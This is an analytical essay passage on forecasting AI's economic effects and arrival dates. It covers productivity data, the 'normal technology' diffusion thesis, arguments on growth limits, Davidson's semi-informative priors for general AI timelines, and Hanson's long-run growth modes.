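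No past boom resembles the extreme scenario. In forecasts based on past booms, the largest boost to a whole economy is about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would raise productivity by 16 per cent over a decade. Transformative AI would have to raise it far more. Economists who estimate AI's effect from the record of electricity or computers therefore assume from the start that AI will not be transformative, at least within ten years, so their forecasts are not evidence that it won't be.

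Task-based estimates depend less on history than forecasts from earlier booms do. They replace the size of an old boom with current evidence about what AI can do, which is an improvement because researchers can test that evidence. But to estimate the speed of adoption, they still rely on an old technology, a cost trend or the assumption that nothing will change.

### Measured effects so far

American productivity has grown faster since generative AI appeared than it did in the 2010s. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth at about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022. That is about one point higher than the 1.0 per cent that Aghion and Bunel give for 2008–17, although the two figures may not cover the same part of the economy. Readers could easily mistake this rise for the boost that Aghion and Bunel predicted.

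However, productivity growth picked up before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when investment in AI was still small, so Syverson concludes that AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, who mostly completed their review in June 2026, also find only small effects so far and think that earlier causes probably explain the pickup. They expect large and lasting effects eventually. The clearest effects they find now are on investment and on prices, where demand for memory chips and other data-centre inputs has helped to raise inflation.

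Comparing industries provides slightly more evidence that AI has raised productivity. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI. But a small group of industries accounted for most of the national gain since late 2022, and AI adoption explained little of the shift. The association could also arise because fast-growing industries buy new technology sooner, as with the electrified industries of the 1920s.

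In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas first wrote that workplace gains from AI had not yet reached the national statistics, but he changed that view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the figures. The revision makes an AI effect more plausible, but AI cannot explain why growth picked up before the technology was in use.

The period chosen affects measurements of the present as much as those of the past. Frey cites annualised labour productivity growth of 1.8 per cent for the last quarter of 2025. A San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running workers and machines harder showed growth of only 0.2 per cent over the year. The first figure is slightly below Syverson's multi-year average of 2.2 per cent, and the second is far below it. One year is too short to judge a technology by, because ordinary swings in productivity growth are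 often larger than the extra 0.8 percentage points a year in Aghion and Bunel's digital boom.

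## The forecast that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect AI to have small effects on national productivity at this stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two computer scientists forecast that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view that AI's abilities alone will determine its effects on the economy.

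Their forecast concerns AI's spread and economic effects, and hardly depends on when general AI arrives. In the keynote, Narayanan agreed that general AI is in one sense already here. Existing models could do a great deal of valuable work if the obstacles to using them were removed, but that might take a couple of decades.

### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages in the development and adoption of a technology. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, individuals start to use the products, and organisations, professions and laws adapt to them. Narayanan's slide deck for the World Bank, which is also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage: large language models, a code editor that uses them, people who build simple apps with AI, and extreme personalisation. For electricity, the last stage included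 the redesign of factories, and the deck repeats the familiar figure of 40 years for factory electrification.

Each stage has its own speed limit, which for products is often reliability. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, completes 70 per cent of its test tasks. A firm can hand those tasks over if the agent always succeeds on the same ones, but if it fails 30 per cent of the time on every task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen steeply but reliability had gained only five to ten percentage points. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the essay, cites an older example from medicine, a model for predicting sepsis from the company Epic that performed poorly in clinical use.

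People also take time to learn what a product can do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. They also report that use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. The low initial use is therefore weaker evidence for slow diffusion than it seems, because a better product removed the obstacle at once, without users having to learn about the models.

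Institutions are harder to change than users' habits. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that habits change slowly but predictably, whereas nobody can predict when an institution like this will reform.

In software development, where AI has spread fastest, a stage of work that AI does not speed up can limit the overall gain. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging code was originally perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a twelve-month project would take eight months, and each team would produce 50% more. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are growing, which would reduce the gain further.

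Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their framework from the general theory of how innovations spread, and they name the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as an influence. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding asks why some countries gained more than others from past industrial revolutions. According to the summary in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), he argues that the winners were the countries whose institutions could spread a new technology across the whole economy, whether or not they had pioneered it. On Ding's account, Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more because it trained many mechanical engineers, who took machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another.

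Ding's cases are good evidence that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention, but they don't show how long spread must take, because Ding compares countries with each other. A country could come out ahead by adopting a technology in ten years while its rivals took twenty, or in forty while they took eighty.

### Why growth might stay below 10 per cent

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion, although they hold the opposite view of AI's capabilities. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they say they think an explosion in what AI can do is already under way and will continue. They still consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.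 They are responding to people such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent.

They base part of their case on how growth compounds. A country growing at 4.7 per cent a year becomes twice as rich in fifteen years, which would already be remarkable. At 16.6 per cent, it becomes ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. They suspect that many people who predict double-digit growth have not worked out how large the economy would become.

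Moll and Imas point out that standard growth theory does not rule out such growth, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits growth. But they think five conditions would all have to hold. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates. The extra output would need buyers, and firms would have to be willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, AI would have to automate research so that technology itself advanced explosively.

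If each of the five conditions had a 70 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 17 per cent. But they are probably not independent. An AI system good enough to automate most of the economy would probably be good at research too, which would make the combined chance higher than 17 per cent.

The spending condition is the most general of the five and does not depend on any particular technology's history. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates it with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does not speed up construction, the economy might only double, because essays are a poor substitute for buildings.

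That result follows if people want the two goods in fixed proportions and each takes half of all work. Even if writing became instant, output would at most double, because the builders would still need as long as before. But if the work AI speeds up made up nine tenths of the economy, the same hundredfold improvement would raise output about nine times. Over fifteen years, output would grow by 4.7 per cent a year in the first case and 16 per cent in the second. To reach 10 per cent a year from this source alone, AI would have to speed up roughly three quarters of all work. The limit depends much more on how many kinds of work AI can do than on how good it is at any one of them.

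Economists disagree about how tight this limit is. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti implies that AI will make output about 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year once AI has automated 50 to 70 per cent of tasks, and even with much tighter bottlenecks there is usually a large acceleration within five years. Epoch AI considers an acceleration that early implausible, which suggests that the model leaves out some important obstacles.

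Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled it out. Moll and Imas could accept that conclusion, since they also think such growth is possible in theory. The two pairs disagree about how likely the obstacles are to be overcome within fifteen years.

Moll and Imas have bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The bet tests a weaker claim than the one in their essay. Growth of 12 per cent in 2032, for example, would contradict the essay but would not lose them the bet.

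### Replacing the forty-year lag

In the case for slow diffusion, electrification illustrates a mechanism, reorganisation, and also supplies a length of time. Reorganisation could take five years or fifty. Narayanan's "couple of decades" is about half the forty-year electricity lag, so it cannot come from simply adding that lag to a start date.

The table replaces the forty years with three other intervals: the time from Japan's first known use of electric drive in cotton spinning to its productivity surge, the roughly ten years in which energy-intensive American industries gained from nearby hydropower, and the time the internet took to reach about 40 per cent of American workers. In the last two columns, AI's whole gain is assumed to arrive evenly over the interval, on top of ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year.

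| Historical interval | Years | End of the interval, counting from ChatGPT in 2022 | Yearly growth if AI doubles output | Yearly growth if AI quadruples output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American factories | 40 | 2062 | 3.8 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
| Japanese factories, from 1903 | 17 | 2039 | 6.2 per cent | 10.7 per cent |
| American industries near hydropower | 10 | 2032 | 9.3 per cent | 17.2 per cent |
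| Internet use at work | 6.5 | 2029 | 13.5 per cent | 26.2 per cent |

The internet row overstates growth because, when the interval ended, three fifths of workers still did not use the internet at work and many firms had barely reorganised around it. The other rows are also rough, since a real gain would arrive faster in some years than in others.

The forecast that AI's effects will take decades depends on the first row. Moll and Imas's 10 per cent limit on growth is less sensitive to the interval if AI's total effect is modest. If AI doubles output, growth stays below 10 per cent in every row except the internet's. If AI quadruples it, only the forty-year interval keeps growth under the limit. Ruling out double-digit growth therefore requires slow diffusion only if AI's total effect is very large.

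The claim that economic effects depend on use, and so come after the capability exists, holds in every row. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as the core of their thesis, and they admit that many readers find it almost tautological. Even so, it implies that people can shape AI's effects after a model exists, though they would have much less time to do so on a ten-year path than on a forty-year one.

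The delays caused by some mechanisms can be estimated without the dynamo comparison. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. But that figure reflects present rules and methods. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now treat such bottlenecks as the starting point for reform, and ask, for instance, what prevents drug developers from doing more of their testing by computer simulation. Successful reforms would shorten the delay, so a forecast based on regulation rests partly on assumptions about politics.

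### AI that does the work of integration

Engineers had to redesign the factories that dynamos powered, and in Ding's account a country's supply of engineers largely determined how far a technology spread. AI might be able to do this kind of work itself. A capable enough system could study a firm's old software, connect itself to it, write new procedures and teach the staff to use them. If so, earlier technologies would be the wrong reference class, because the lags in their spread partly reflect how long people took to do these jobs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects to the essay's choice of reference class.

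In a review published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues connect this argument with Tom Davidson's 2023 model of a "takeoff", in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. In the model, under a wide range of assumptions, AI goes from slightly accelerating research to fully replacing human researchers in only a few years. The results depend mainly on how quickly and completely AI can automate research tasks, which nobody knows. No one has systematically replicated the model.

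Davidson's model also gives only indirect evidence about adoption. AI research happens largely on computers, inside companies that are eager to use their own products. Hospitals and building firms face different obstacles, and faster AI research speeds adoption there only if the resulting systems can overcome them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development, does forecast systems with such abilities. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors updated their forecasting model, which uses as its threshold AI that at least matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. A system that met this definition could do most of the desk work of integration. The two camps therefore disagree about both when such a system will exist and how much would still slow its spread.

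Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main limits lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. But in a footnote to their guide, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it automates AI research. These statements are in some tension, because self-improvement should make little difference if the outside limits are independent of AI's abilities. The concession seems closer to the truth, because some of these limits are shortages of skilled labour. Narayanan's list of barriers includes connecting AI to old databases and writing down what experienced staff know, and better AI might do both jobs.

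Law, trust and physical construction can still slow the spread of AI, however capable it is. A hospital that wants two years of results before it relies on a system has to wait two years. Legislators have to agree before they change a law, and workers or patients may resist. For this reason, *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates faster progress in models from faster economic change, and suggests that better capabilities will remove fewer of these barriers than people often assume.

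Construction is probably a looser limit than the other two. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones. They had to build factories, roads and power stations quickly, so construction does not rule out such growth. But those countries started from a low level and could copy designs that others had already tested. AI might make up for the lack of tested designs if it could find good ones with little trial and error, but rich countries would still have far more existing buildings, equipment and rules to replace.

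### What would change each side's mind

Sarma and colleagues recognise that the data so far fit both sides. Nearly half of American workers use generative AI at work, so the barriers to trying it seem low, but it assists only a small share of all work hours. That could mean that deeper integration is slow or merely that it has only begun. Sarma and colleagues think the dispute may remain unresolved until much more capable systems face the same barriers.

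AI companies have integrated AI into their own work faster than anyone else so far. Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the code merged at the company rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 per cent by May 2026. The company's position resembles that of the early factories next to hydroelectric plants. Its programmers have cheap access to the technology, know how to use it and need no regulator's approval, so their experience shows how quickly work can change when most barriers are absent. That experience is a poor guide to how quickly hospitals will change, and the share of code Claude writes does not measure productivity.

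Kapoor and colleagues have evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research projects and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This counts against the idea that AI research was close to full automation at the time. Newer models could produce a different result, and the group plans to repeat the test regularly.

A more direct test of whether AI speeds up its own adoption would be to measure how long firms take between buying an AI system and relying on it in their main business. OpenAI has sent its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere make that transition. If AI can take over integration work, firms should need fewer engineers for fewer months, probably first in lightly regulated industries. If both numbers also fell sharply in hospitals and construction, that would be strong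 evidence against the forecast that AI will take decades to spread. If AI matched expert engineers at integration work but installations took as long as before, that would seriously weaken the view that AI speeds up its own adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor make few dated predictions. They told the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 would look much like 2025, and they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. Their most specific predictions are about what AI will be able to do. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. If it did, that would weaken their case against superintelligence, but it would not show that firms or hospitals were adopting AI any faster.

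Moll and Imas's claim is easier to check. A single year of growth above 10 per cent before the late 2030s would be strong evidence against it, unless the economy was rebounding from a deep recession. Growth of 6 or 7 per cent for several years would be well above their baseline but would not refute the claim.

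## Estimating the arrival of general AI from the start of the field

One way to forecast when general AI will arrive, as opposed to how fast it will spread, is to start from the number of years researchers have spent trying to build it. Davidson (2021) turned that number into a probability in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He defined general AI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

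Davidson considered how likely general AI should seem to someone who had been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Each year this person learns how much time, research and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has built general AI yet, but hears nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson's central estimate was that in 2021 this person should have seen an 8 per cent chance of general AI arriving by the end of 2036. Other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent. He chose 2036 partly to allow a comparison with a 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, the organisation's chief executive, who had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10 per cent.

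### Laplace's rule of succession

The method starts from a puzzle set by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. An observer knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance is equally likely. The answer is then:

*chance that the sun rises tomorrow = (N + 1) / (N + 2)*

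Laplace's rule of succession amounts to assuming that the observer had already seen one sunrise and one failed sunrise before the count began. After three real sunrises, the rule gives an 80 per cent chance of a fourth.

General AI was not developed in any of the 64 years from the Dartmouth workshop to the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1 in 66. The chance of failure in all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 80 per cent, which leaves about a 20 per cent chance of success by the end of 2036.

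Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 per cent chance of building general AI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance in their first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. It falls to 83 per cent if each attempt lasts two years and rises to 99 per cent if each lasts a month.

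He is equally suspicious of the popular rule of thumb that something that has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. Nobody expects a new building that has stood for a month to come down next month, because most buildings last much longer than that. Laplace's rule leaves out this kind of background knowledge.

### Four choices

To put the background knowledge back, Davidson treats Laplace's rule as one setting of a more general formula with four inputs.

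The first-trial probability, p, is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, as judged before anyone has tried. Laplace's rule sets it at one half. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures change the forecaster's mind, and Laplace's rule sets it at one. The start date determines how many failures count. Finally, the forecaster has to decide what a trial is, which could be a calendar year or a certain amount of research or computing. After n failed trials:

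*chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/p + n/v)*

Suppose p, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/100, and a hundred years pass without success. The yearly chance then falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the changes with ten and a tenth unreasonable, and prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. If p is 1/300, going from 0.5 to 1 raises the forecast for 2036 only from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent.

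With one virtual success, the chance of success within the next m years simplifies to:

*m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)*

If p is 1/300 and the count starts in 1956, the probability of general AI arriving between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036 is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 per cent. Using one virtual success also makes p easy to interpret, because there is an even chance of success within the first 1/p − 1 trials. A forecaster who chooses 1/300 therefore assumes that, in 1956, general AI seemed about as likely to take more than 299 years as less.

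### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson looked for p in four reference classes. The last column of the table puts each value into the formula above, counting from 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of general AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.5 per cent; 4.2 per cent; 12 per cent |
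| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 8.9 or 4.2 per cent |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7 per cent |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4 per cent |

He considers the first class the most informative, because building general AI has been a central aim of a scientific field since 1956. He lists eleven technological and scientific successes, which took a median of 75 years. Using 75 years as the median for general AI would make p 1/76 and the forecast about 10 per cent. But the list contains only successes, and including fields that failed would lower the estimate by an unknown amount. He chooses the cautious 1/300, which implies a 25 per cent chance of success within a century, partly to correct for this.

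The second class checks whether the method's yearly chance of success is too high. By Davidson's count, scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society. If each had a high yearly chance of success, several should arrive every decade, but he expected less than one every twenty years. The third class provides a similar check. History contains perhaps two developments on the scale of general AI, and the chance of general AI arriving in a given year cannot exceed the chance of some development of that scale arriving.

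Conjectures have the best data of the four classes. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But Davidson gives conjectures the least weight, because proving a theorem is very different from building general AI. The rate also comes from a time when people had to find the proofs themselves.

His preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300 or perhaps higher. He does not use a formula to combine the four classes, and he calls all of the arguments "fairly weak".

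### Changing the start date

The choice of 1956 looks as arbitrary as the start dates for electricity or steam. Davidson tried four others: about 2000, when a billion dollars first bought computing power comparable to a human brain's; 1945, the date of the first digital computer; about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols; and 5000 BC, which stands for the view that people have always tried to automate their work. The table gives the chance of general AI by 2036 for each date and each value of p. For comparison, the first column of results applies the same formula to Laplace's value of one half.

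| Start date | p = 1/2 | p = 1/50 | p = 1/100 | p = 1/300 | p = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 1650 | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1945 | 17% | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 20% | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 43% | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles the forecast when p is 1/2 but raises it by only about half a percentage point when p is 1/300. When p is 1/2, the formula's denominator is 1 + 64 + 16, where 64 is the number of years of failure. Starting in 2000 removes 44 of those years and cuts the denominator by more than half. When p is 1/300, the denominator is 299 + 64 + 16, so removing the same 44 years makes little difference.

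People learn little from a failure they expected. Davidson's example is a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. A traveller who had expected rain every other day would lower the estimated chance of rain tomorrow from 1/2 to 1/12. One who had expected it once in fifty days would lower the estimate only from 1/50 to 1/60, and would reach nearly the same figure after eight or twelve dry days. Similarly, someone who thought in 1956 that general AI would probably take centuries should have learned little from 64 years without it.

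The choice of p matters much more. Within his preferred range, and counting from 1956, the forecast chance of general AI by 2036 runs from 1.5 to 8.9 per cent. On this model, the failures so far cannot alone justify a very low forecast, although many people argue that general AI must be far away because researchers have been trying for so long. Anyone who puts the chance well below 5 per cent must either have believed before the work began that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, or be relying on evidence that the model leaves out.

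The 5000 BC row gives about 0.2 per cent whatever the value of p, but it treats a year in the Bronze Age as an attempt equal to a year in the 1990s. Davidson therefore weighted earlier years by world population, economic growth or technological progress. With these weights, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast rises to about 3 per cent when p is 1/300.

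Under this weighting, the start date and p are partly interchangeable. Starting in 5000 BC with p at 1/100 and 139 failures before 1956 gives the same forecasts as starting in 1956 with p at 1/239. People who disagree about when the quest for AI began may therefore disagree only about how hard it looked in 1956.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. In a second version of the model, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total research done on AI so far, measured in researcher-years. Davidson uses percentages because he does not know even the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because each additional researcher-year usually achieves less than the one before.

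If AI research grew as fast as American research overall, about 4.3 per cent a year, this version would give the same answer as counting years. In his preferred source, the number of AI papers grows by about 11 per cent a year. At that rate, each calendar year contains as many 1 per cent increases as two and a half years of growth at 4.3 per cent. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159, the next sixteen years count as about 40, and the forecast is 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent.

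This doubles the calendar-year figure, but it depends on a poorly measured growth rate. Estimates of AI's growth rate ranged from 3 to 21 per cent a year, which would give forecasts of 3 to 11 per cent. If 8.6 per cent is the normal growth rate for a research field, the central forecast falls back to about 5 per cent.

In the third version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far, so the forecast depends on future spending. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. With p set to the equivalent of 1/300, Davidson gets a 7 per cent chance of general AI by 2036 if the largest run that year costs $100 million, and 13 per cent if it costs $100 billion.

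He also tried using biology to set p. In one case, general AI has an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, roughly 10²⁴ operations. In another, the chance reaches one half only when a run matches all the computation in the nervous systems of animals throughout evolution, roughly 10⁴¹ operations. The second case makes general AI look much harder but gives the higher forecast, about 17 per cent against 12, because of its start date. It starts counting failures only when a training run first uses as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks, so almost none had accumulated by 2020.

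The table compares the three definitions. For computing power, the estimates in the central and high p columns already include a 50% weight on a late start.

| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1 per cent more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1 per cent more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

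The start date matters more when effort is growing quickly. Rapid growth means more failed trials before 2020, so a forecaster who starts counting later discards more evidence.

To reach the overall figure of 8 per cent, Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30 per cent and left 10 per cent for the possibility that general AI is impossible. He then shifted weight towards the definitions that made the failures up to 2020 least surprising. This adjustment can have odd effects. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 20 per cent chance that general AI is impossible and counts in calendar years. Raising p from 1/50 to 1/10 then lowers the forecast for 2036 from 7.9 to 5.9 per cent. A forecaster who starts with the higher p would have expected success long ago, and so should now put the chance that general AI is impossible at 67 per cent.

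The combined forecast in Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives general AI about an 11 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100, so the median arrival date is after 2100.

### Objections

The most common complaint is that invention does not work like a series of lottery draws. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's article *Grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines* argued that there is no clear first trial and that the chance of success cannot be constant. Thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, the commenter wrote, but by the late nineteenth century other people had supplied the missing pieces and success was close to inevitable. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of filament materials with little idea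 which would work, much as the model assumes. The first commenter answered that Edison's search was only the last stretch of nearly a century of work on electric lighting.

The critic seems right about the history, but this changes the forecast less than one might expect. Davidson built versions of the model in which general AI requires several independent achievements. In these, the chance of success starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He set each version to give the same chance of success within the first century as the simple model. With p at 1/300, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent in the simple model to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. The forecast rises because the early decades have almost no chance of success in these versions, so their share of the century's total moves to later decades.

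This reply depends on the forecaster not knowing how many achievements remain. If a forecaster using Laplace's value of p knew that two independent achievements were still missing in 2020, the chance by 2036 would fall from 20 to 4 per cent, and with three it would be below 1 per cent. The person in isolation cannot know how many remain, but an AI researcher might have a reasonable idea.

A more serious objection is that the model ignores partial progress. Davidson agrees that this makes its near-term forecasts too high, because existing systems in 2021 were clearly far from general AI. He corrected for this by assuming that general AI could not arrive before the end of 2025, which lowered the 8 per cent estimate to 4.6 per cent. He also says that people should not rely on such a model when they can measure how far they have come and how fast they are progressing, as engineers could with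 the number of transistors on a chip.

The choice of reference classes depends most on judgement. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. For p, a factor of three gives a range of about 1/900 to 1/100. His reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and the time between a technology's conception and its realisation. His two examples of the latter lead to very different forecasts. Computers took roughly a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, which as a median would give a forecast of about 9 per cent. Flight took two thousand years or more, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which would give less than 1 per cent.

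One could test the method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter and see how often it was right. Davidson suggested this as future work but did not do it, so nobody knows whether events that such a model gives an 8 per cent chance happen about 8 per cent of the time.

One academic reviewer objected to reducing so much uncertainty to a single probability. Suppose four out of five equally credible forecasts put general AI far off and one puts it near. Preparing for it is worth 3 if it is near and nothing if it is far, while not preparing is worth 1 in either case. Preparing is therefore worth 0.6 on average, less than not preparing. But someone who wants to limit their worst possible regret would prepare, because preparing could leave them at most 1 worse off than the alternative, while not preparing could leave them 2 worse off. Davidson accepted that averaging the forecasts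 suits only people who want the best average result, and left other decision rules for later work.

### What has happened since 2020

Some of the report's inputs went out of date quickly. Its cautious spending assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. The higher spending assumption, which produces a higher forecast, would have been the better choice for the version based on computing power.

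If general AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the field will have had 70 years of failure, with ten years left until the end of 2036. In the calendar-year version, by contrast, with p at 1/300, the yearly chance will then have fallen over six years from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent. In those six years, AI systems went from writing plausible paragraphs to writing most of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software. Even Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, now agrees that general AI is in one sense already here. The calculation leaves out this progress because it assumes a forecaster who has been isolated since 1956.

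Davidson also moved away from the prior. In his 2023 takeoff model, which treats AI research as part of the economy, AI can do all paid cognitive work by about 2040. In his 2021 forecast, the chance of general AI does not reach 10 per cent until about 2044. The 2021 report had already noted that expert surveys and a parallel study of computing requirements pointed to earlier dates, and that people should rely less on the prior as they became more confident in such evidence.

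People later argued about low probabilities of AGI by 2036. The forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* mentions a concession of "10% AGI probability by 2036", and its writer asks whether people who dissented in the right direction before ChatGPT had any power over substantial funding.

How far recent progress should move a forecast from the prior depends on how much more likely that progress is if general AI is near. Suppose the developments since 2020 were ten times as likely if general AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. The central estimate of 8 per cent then rises to about 47 per cent. The ratio of ten is a guess, and a forecaster who has already counted the growth in computing power as extra trials should not count it again as evidence. But even a modest ratio changes the forecast more than any plausible change of start date. Forecasts for the next decade should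 therefore rely mostly on direct evidence of what AI systems can do.

The prior still matters, because people with different priors reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In the calendar-year version, evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten raises the forecast to 13 per cent if p is 1/1000 and to 50 per cent if p is 1/100. If p is 1/300, the forecast is 31 per cent counting from 1956 and 33 per cent counting from 2000.

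## Extrapolating the long-run growth of the world economy

The broadest reference class for transformative AI is the entire history of economic growth. World output probably took thousands of years to double in the Stone Age, and it doubled between 2000 and 2019. Some researchers extend this acceleration into the future and conclude that another leap in growth is likely within decades. They forecast economic growth rather than the arrival of general AI. Their data contain nothing about AI, and they add it afterwards as the most plausible cause of such a leap.

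The forecasts depend on how forecasters divide history into eras. Some see a few eras of steady growth separated by sharp changes, while others see one continuous acceleration.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides the past two million years into growth modes, eras in which world output doubles at regular intervals. He uses 54 estimates of world output. The early estimates use population as a proxy for output, because most people lived near subsistence until about 1800.

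Hanson fitted the data in two ways. One adds together four curves, each with its own doubling time. The other uses three curves and lets each change of mode be sharp or gradual:

*output = (older mode^a + newer mode^a)^(1/a)*

If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes the two modes overlap for a long time. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the switch from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. These estimates make sense because farmers and foragers competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

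| Mode | Doubling time, four modes | Dominant from | Doubling time, three modes | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
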